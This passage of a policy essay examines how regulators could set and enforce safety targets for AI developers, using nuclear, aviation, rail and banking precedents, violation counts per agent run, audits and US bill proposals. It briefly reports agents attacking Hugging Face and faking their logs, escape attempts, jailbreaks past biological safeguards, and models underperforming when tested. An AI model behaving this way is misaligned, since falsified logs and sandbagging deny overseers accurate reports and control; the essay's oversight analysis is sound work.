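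Anthropic may be able to produce good figures in future. It plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior. The same logs could record how many runs took place, how long they lasted and what access each agent had. Since the company already needs the logs for security, counting runs should take little extra work.

### Short-lived models and shared faults

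An engine type can fly for decades, but a frontier model may be its developer's most capable for only a couple of months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. The two Opus models never completed the simulated network attack in 25 attempts between them, while Mythos Preview completed it 6 times in 10. Anyone who relied on the Opus models' record would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview.

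A developer can still measure frequent failures within a model's short life. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's latest model for 61 days. To show that a failure rate is below 0.2 per 1,000 runs, a developer needs 15,000 runs without a failure, or about 250 a day over that period. To show that a rarer failure happens less than once in a million runs, it would need 3 million, or about 49,000 a day. For rare failures, the developer has to use evidence from older models, for instance through the Bayesian method that US reactors use, and justify how much weight it gives that evidence.

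Copies of one model also tend to fail together, as the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents suggests. Copies given the same task and tools can make the same mistake at about the same time, whereas pumps in different plants may wear out at different times.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent runs the data is worth:

independent runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

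Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number in each group that shares a task or setup, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If a developer makes 10,000 runs in groups of 100 and *ρ* is only 0.1, the data is worth about 920 independent runs. A clean record would show a rate below about 3.3 per 1,000, compared with 0.3 if all the runs were independent. Developers could estimate *ρ* from their logs, but few outsiders could do so from a published total.

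One benefit of correlated failures is that a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once, whereas an airline has to repair its engines one by one. A count of distinct causes would therefore be useful alongside a count of violations.

### Catastrophes with no record

OpenAI sets its thresholds to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an area of risk most closely only if, among other requirements, the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without frontier AI. The framework therefore concentrates on harms that can have no direct record in advance. OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that harms that have never occurred may still need significant safeguards.

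When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they decided they could not yet propose a numerical threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, the success rate and the casualties all have to come from expert judgment. For cyberattacks, they could at least compare their assumptions with surveys and breach records.

Experiments can help with part of the estimate. In Anthropic's trials, experts with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a task related to biological weapons as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning. With Opus 4.6 it apparently fell slightly. The trials were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so it is uncertain whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was below 2. A model might also detect that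 it is being tested and help less than it could.

Records of smaller failures could help developers estimate how likely individual steps towards a catastrophe are. For example, a developer can measure how often a jailbreak gets dangerous biological instructions past its safeguards. Halving that rate would halve the risk from people who depend on a jailbreak, if nothing else changed. But an attacker also has to obtain materials, produce the agent and spread it, and jailbreak data doesn't measure how likely those steps are to succeed. Attackers may have several ways to complete a step. If two independent routes to the materials each work 10% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 19% of the time, so closing one cuts the risk by only about half.

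Bank regulators had a milder version of this problem. They had records of some very large losses but still could not reliably estimate losses in the worst year in a thousand. An AI developer with no catastrophes on record has even less data for such an estimate.

### Targets that data could support now

Boundary violations per 1,000 agent runs are the best candidate for a target because they are common enough to count and occur in systems that developers control. If a developer makes 25,000 runs a month at a rate of 0.4 violations per 1,000, it will average 10 violations a month. With an alarm set at 16 violations a month, chance alone would trigger it in about 5% of months. If the rate doubled, the alarm would go off in the first month about 84% of the time, probably while the model was still in use. These figures assume independent runs, so the developer would need a higher alarm level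 if violations tend to cluster.

Data could support a few other targets as well:

- the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed in a standard test
- the share of boundary violations that the developer's own monitoring detects before an outsider reports them
- how often identity checks give restricted models to people who should not have them.

Blocked escape attempts are useful to count but make a poor target. A developer could reduce the number by making agents safer or by watching them less closely, and readers couldn't tell which from the total alone.

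The first targets for violations in ordinary use would have to be provisional, because developers do not yet count runs in the same way. Six months of data under one definition would probably be enough to find the median developer's rate. The UK Institute's tests could help identify a developer that reports few violations but whose models break rules unusually often when tested.

No developer's incident data could support a target such as less than one chance in a million per year of a biological catastrophe. Even a thousand developer-years without such a catastrophe would show only that the risk was below about 3 in 1,000 per year, and only if developers' risks stayed the same throughout. For these harms, developers still have to rely on capability thresholds and expert judgment. The total cybercrime that one developer's models enable is an intermediate case, because losses happen every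 day but nobody yet has the records to link them to a particular model.

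## Designing a duty that can be enforced on AI developers

The duty that a regulator could enforce soonest would require developers to count agent runs and boundary violations by a common method, and to investigate and report when violations cross an alarm level. A legal maximum violation rate would be a stronger duty, but with the data a regulator could get today, the regulator could prove only large breaches. Any version of the duty depends on developers counting honestly, so the law also has to make hidden violations easier to find.

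### The cases compared

| Case | Who sets the target | Who holds the pool | Exposure known? | What crossing a level triggers | Sanction | How it failed, or how firms could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear maintenance rule | Plant owner | Industry body (INPO) | Rarely in 1995, often now | Owner finds the cause and may have to set a goal | Citation for poor monitoring or correction, not for a missed goal | Loose criteria; failures classed as not preventable |
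| US reactor oversight | NRC | NRC | Yes | More inspection | Up to a shutdown order | Old levels leave nearly every plant green; indicators missed Davis-Besse |
| Airline engine shutdowns | FAA | FAA, from manufacturers' reports | Yes | Review, and a report within 30 days | None for the crossing itself | Engines throttled back to idle do not count |
| EU railway targets | EU formula for each country | EU rail agency | Yes | Report on causes, sometimes a plan | None | Countries with poor records get looser limits |
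| Injury rates at Network Rail | Company | Company | Yes | Lower place in league tables | Contract terms | Staff and contractors hid injuries |
| Bank capital models | Bank's model, at a level regulators fixed | Bank consortium (ORX) | Partly | Higher capital requirement | Cost of the capital | Results that nobody could compare |
| US automated-vehicle crashes | Nobody | NHTSA | Only if the company publishes it | No level to cross | Fines for missing or false reports | Late and incomplete reports |
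| INPO plant ratings | INPO and its members | INPO | Yes, in later data | Pressure from other owners | Higher insurance premiums | Peach Bottom's managers ignored criticism |
| US state AI laws | Developer | State agencies | No | No level to cross | Fines for not reporting or not following a framework | Definition too narrow for the Hugging Face breach |

Most of these regulators look more closely at a firm that crosses a level, and none fines a firm for the crossing alone. This makes sense because a small firm can cross a level through bad luck. The engine rule is the best model for AI agents because it combines a fixed number with known exposure and a compulsory review.

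### Choosing a target and explaining any departure

In the invented example, developers A to E each completed 10,000 agent runs and recorded 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 boundary violations, respectively. The pooled mean is 0.4 violations per 1,000 runs, and the median developer's rate is 0.2.

A law could let each developer choose its target but require an explanation for any target looser than the median. Suppose E chooses 1.2 violations per 1,000 runs and explains that its agents do longer tasks, which an inspector can check in E's logs. If E's runs average six hours and the other four developers' average one hour, E had 12 violations in 60,000 hours and the others had 8 in 40,000. Both rates are 0.2 per 1,000 hours, so run length explains the whole difference. If E's runs average only two hours, its rate is 0.6 per 1,000 hours, three times the others', and the explanation fails.

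The inspector could also prove that a developer set no target or gave no explanation. The inspector would find it harder to refute a claim that E's customers assign riskier tasks, because there is no agreed measure of how risky a task is. The law should therefore make the developer prove its explanation, which the US nuclear maintenance rule does not do.

E could also lower its rate by changing what counts as a run. If it split each six-hour run into six one-hour runs, its 12 violations would be spread over 60,000 runs instead of 10,000, and its rate would drop from 1.2 to 0.2 per 1,000 runs even though its agents behaved no better. The regulator would have to define a run, and should also collect the total hours that agents run.

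### A review after an alarm

A law could instead let developers set their own targets and specify only an alarm level. If that level were six violations in 10,000 runs, only developer E would cross it. E might then have 30 days to find the causes and send the regulator a report.

This is the easiest form to enforce. An inspector has to prove only that the count reached six and that the report was late, missing or incomplete. E would gain little by arguing that it was unlucky, because reaching six would not itself be a violation. It could still dispute the count, or file a report that blames a minor setting, and change nothing. The regulator would need the power to reject a poor report and demand a better one.

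The alarm would often miss moderate problems. A developer with a true rate of 0.4, twice the median, would reach six violations in only about 21% of years, compared with 93% for a developer with a true rate of 1.0. Increasing the number of runs to 30,000, with an alarm level of 12 violations, would raise the chance of detecting a developer with a rate of 0.4 to 54%, while a developer with a rate of 0.2 would set off the alarm only about 2% of the time.

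If the count restarted every January, a developer with five violations in November might postpone its riskiest tests until the new year. A rolling 12-month count, as in the engine rule, gives it less reason to wait.

### A legal maximum

The regulator could also turn the pooled rate into a maximum for every developer. With a limit of 0.4 per 1,000 runs, A to D comply and E does not. With a limit of 0.2, D is over as well, but its three violations could easily be bad luck.

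Before punishing a developer, a regulator should have to show that chance is an unlikely explanation for the developer's violations. A developer whose true rate is exactly 0.4 will record eight or more violations in 10,000 runs just over 5% of the time, and nine or more about 2% of the time. A regulator that wants less than a 5% risk of punishing a compliant developer therefore has to wait for nine violations. It could prove its case against E, but a developer whose true rate was 0.8, twice the legal maximum, would reach nine in only about 41% of years.

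The developer could contest almost everything, including the definition of a violation, whether its runs were independent, and whether the other developers' agents do comparable work. It could also dilute its record. If E added 20,000 short, easy runs with no violations, its rate would fall to 12 in 30,000, exactly the maximum. The regulator could prevent this by setting separate limits for different kinds of run, but each limit would then rest on less data.

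### Making a poor record expensive

A developer's record could instead affect its insurance premiums or capital requirements. In this example, an insurer charges $10 million a year at the pooled rate of 0.4. To reduce the effect of luck, it adds each developer's own record to a baseline of 4 violations in 10,000 runs, representing the industry's experience, much as the reactor index does.

| Developer | Violations | Combined rate per 1,000 runs | Yearly charge |
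|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | $6.25 million |
| B and C | 2 each | 0.30 | $7.5 million each |
| D | 3 | 0.35 | $8.75 million |
| E | 12 | 0.80 | $20 million |

Nobody has to prove a breach, and D pays slightly more after one unlucky event instead of being found in breach. An inspector would only need to check the counts and the arithmetic. But each violation adds $1.25 million to the charge, which gives developers a reason to dispute or hide it. If E persuaded the insurer that its 12 violations were one incident, it would save $13.75 million a year.

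A charge based on common violations would leave out catastrophes, which an insurer would have to price separately.

### Hidden incidents

Suppose E reports 2 of its 12 violations. An inspector who reads a random 500 of the 10,000 run logs has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten that E hid. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspector would have to read about 2,600 logs. At 15 minutes each, this would take one person about four months.

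Inspectors could save time by concentrating on runs that had internet access or set off a security alert. They could also use software to search every log. But OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the Hugging Face attack, so developers should keep some records where agents cannot edit them, such as network traffic logs on a separate system. Developers would have to pay for this storage, and inspectors would see more customer data.

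Employees may know about incidents that inspectors miss. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill released in June 2026, would protect those who report violations of federal AI law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double back pay.

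### Reclassified incidents

E might report all 12 events but describe most of them as planned tests or harmless mistakes. To prevent this, the regulator could have software apply a fixed rule, such as counting every connection to an address outside the agent's permitted list. Developers would report both the raw total and the number of distinct causes. E could then argue that one faulty setting caused all 12 events, but they would still be included in the total.

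A fixed rule also counts trivial events, and the regulator would have to revise it as agents change. Developers would then need to count events under both the old and new rules for a few months, or nobody could tell a real improvement from a change in definition.

Even agreeing on a first definition can take years. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's policy proposals, Khan (2026) points out that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, but the US still has no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. A regulator could start sooner with one or two kinds of violation that software can detect.

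### Targets anchored to a poor average

Like the reactor fleet's records, pooled AI data cannot show that a whole industry is careless. If every developer in the example had twice as many violations, the median would simply double to 0.4.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards that never fall below those already in force. The regulator would consider industry practice but not simply average it. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require more of all developers in the next review. Technical requirements could loosen as safety research advances, provided that the public's margin of safety did not shrink.

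If a standard can only tighten, one lucky year can make it permanently too strict. Suppose all five developers have a true violation rate of 0.2. There is about a 52% chance that at least one will record no violations in a given year. If the regulator then made the best record the standard, it would permanently require zero violations because one developer had been lucky. The median is less sensitive to luck, but it would still fall to 0.1 or lower about a third of the time. The regulator should therefore tighten a numerical limit only after several periods of better results, or when it can identify the safeguard that caused the improvement. The drawback is that a weak standard stays in force for longer.

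### Penalties that discourage reporting

The obvious remedy is to punish concealment much more heavily than a poor record. For quarterly reports on automated AI research, ARI proposes never penalizing a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and the same principle would suit violation counts. The drawback is that a developer could honestly report terrible results year after year without penalty. A regulator could therefore penalize a developer that repeatedly crossed the alarm level and did not correct the causes.

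The penalty for concealment also has to be large enough to make hiding violations unprofitable. Under the insurance charge above, E would save $12.5 million a year by hiding ten violations. If an inspector had a 40% chance of finding them, the fine would have to exceed about $31 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would total only $10 million, even if each hidden event counted separately.

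The draft Great American AI Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day. Anthropic (2026) proposes penalties that increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, doubts that even billion-dollar fines would be enough on their own and wants the government to be able to force compliance. He also worries that a federal law might be enforced selectively or not at all. A larger maximum fine would not solve that problem, and could make it worse by giving officials more power over companies they disliked.

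### Regulators with less expertise than developers

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that it is much easier for a regulator to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to design them. An official who could not build a secure test environment might still notice that E's explanation covered only half its violations. This is a reason to make developers explain their choices, as long as the regulator has enough expertise to recognize a poor explanation.

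Schuett and colleagues want governments to build that expertise urgently, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. These regulators would learn faster but might become too sympathetic to the company. Rotating them between developers would reduce this risk, although they would need time to learn how each new company works.

Enforcement also takes money. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Khan notes that only about five frontier developers exist, so a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could.

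### Outside auditors

An outside auditor could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, whether the framework is good enough, and whether the developer's violation counts are correct. A target would be of little use without the last check, because a developer could follow every step of its framework and still report 2 violations when there were 12.

The draft Great American AI Act would require each large developer to hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI, who would judge both compliance and whether the developer's framework was adequate. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. ARI would instead have the government do all the examinations at first and let private auditors help check compliance later. The government alone would always judge adequacy, because that decision shapes the next set of standards.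 ARI's approach seems safer, at least until auditors have a record that others can evaluate.

Developers that choose their own auditors may look for the least demanding one. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. ARI proposes passing audit fees through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of an auditor's revenue that may come from one developer, and rotating auditors. These safeguards require a pool of qualified auditors to choose from, which does not yet exist.

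The draft Act would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. This might attract more firms to auditing, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful. ARI would consider limited protection, but only while the government also did its own examination.

ARI's plan would eventually have two examiners for each area of risk, and a regulator could compare their findings to estimate how many violations both had missed. Suppose one examiner finds eight violations in E's logs and another, working independently, finds six, four of which the first also found. The first examiner caught four of the second's six, or two-thirds. If the first examiner's eight are also two-thirds of all violations, the total is about 12. Together the examiners found ten, so they missed about two. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. The estimate is too low if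 some violations are so well hidden that both examiners are likely to miss them.

### Principles and specific rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply. More specific rules would follow as safety practices mature and regulators learn more. Schuett and colleagues think developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, and that detailed rules would discourage them from doing so.

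Principles are harder to enforce than rules, as the NRC found, and leave developers less certain about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues think that the few large companies involved can handle the uncertainty. They also acknowledge that developers' commercial incentives could be a reason to choose either approach, because a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit the wording of a rule.

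They think some requirements can already be specific, including the kinds of information developers must report. They also suggest that a standards body could specify how well a model must resist jailbreaks and leave the method to the developer. Such a requirement would be a safety target if the body put a number on it.

For boundary violations, this argument supports a specific rule for counting them and a broader duty to keep the rate acceptably low. Within months, a regulator could require every developer to report runs, hours and violations in a common form. It could then begin a review when the rate reaches the alarm level, and decide after a year or two whether the data could support a legal maximum.

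### What current federal proposals would require

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists seven requirements for a national framework, including risk evaluations, annual outside audits and reports of critical safety incidents involving deployed models. None would require developers to set a safety target or check one against other developers' experience. OpenAI also wants legal certainty for companies that share lessons from incidents, which would make a voluntary pool easier to run. It wants CAISI to test the most capable models before release, but without the power to block their release.

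Anthropic's proposed obligations for developers do not include a duty to use pooled data or set targets either. They would require a risk report at least every six months and a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. Some of Anthropic's enforcement options would let an agency stop a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation. However, Anthropic also suggests a limit under which the agency could act only on a fixed list of violations, not on its own assessment of risk. This would be a problem for a duty based on pooled data, because the agency could do little about E's record unless Congress added an excessive violation rate to the list.

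ARI comes closer because its regulator would set binding standards and use findings from every developer's examination to revise them. Developers would also have to express their thresholds in terms of model behavior or test results. A threshold could be a maximum violation rate, but it wouldn't have to be.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act to get feedback before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Under the draft, auditors would assess whether a developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The official summary does not mention pooled incident data. The draft would block state laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years, so Congress could displace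 state reporting duties without setting a target to replace them.

In July the two sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill on audits and transparency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An acceptable level could become a safety target if someone expressed it as a rate an auditor could measure.

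DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the June draft within hours. Industry, civil society and labor groups also objected, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### The case against a mandate now

A good argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what to measure. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something in AI systems that improve themselves cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. Agent violations are easier to define, but developers still count them differently. A target set now could be wrong by a factor of ten and hard to change, since US agencies normally have to consult the public and justify each revision of a binding rule. ICAO's retreat from mandatory targets also supports waiting.

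A target could also draw attention to the wrong risks. If a developer's executives had to answer for boundary violations every quarter, they might move engineers from biological weapons safeguards to fixing minor permission errors. This would lower the violation rate but make the company more dangerous.

Another objection is that audit and testing requirements could, as Khan warns, impose new costs on a startup just as it reaches the frontier.

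These are strong reasons not to set a legal maximum yet, but much weaker reasons not to require developers to count violations, because waiting will not produce comparable data unless developers agree on a definition and publish the results. A company has little reason to publish first if its record will look bad beside rivals that report nothing. Congress could limit the harm from a mistake by starting with one or two kinds of violation and giving the duty an expiry date. ARI proposes that its whole system end after nine years unless Congress renews it, though a counting rule for such a fast-moving technology should probably have a shorter trial.

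### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Nuclear plants have risk models that link a pump's failures to core damage, but AI developers have no comparable model linking permission errors to a catastrophe. A regulator could learn that E's agents break rules six times as often as B's, but could not conclude that E is six times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

Unlike pumps, AI models also face attackers, who look for a new jailbreak when a developer blocks the old one. A record of past failures therefore goes out of date faster for an AI model than for a pump, even if the model stays the same.

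The industries also differ in size. The US has about 95 reactors, many with similar equipment. A median across five AI developers is a single company's result, so if that company changes how it counts, the benchmark changes for everyone. Pooling many kinds of agent run would give the regulator more data, but the data would still come from the same few companies, and their models would be no more alike.

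Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by the government's own experts and later moved towards principles. For AI, they recommend starting with principles and moving towards concrete rules, because AI regulators have much less expertise of their own. The NRC also has the power to shut down a plant, whereas OpenAI's proposal would deny CAISI the power to block a model.

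The comparison works best for routine operation, where companies can learn from one another's failures. For that purpose, a regulator needs consistent counts of failures and good descriptions of their causes, but not a model of existential catastrophe.
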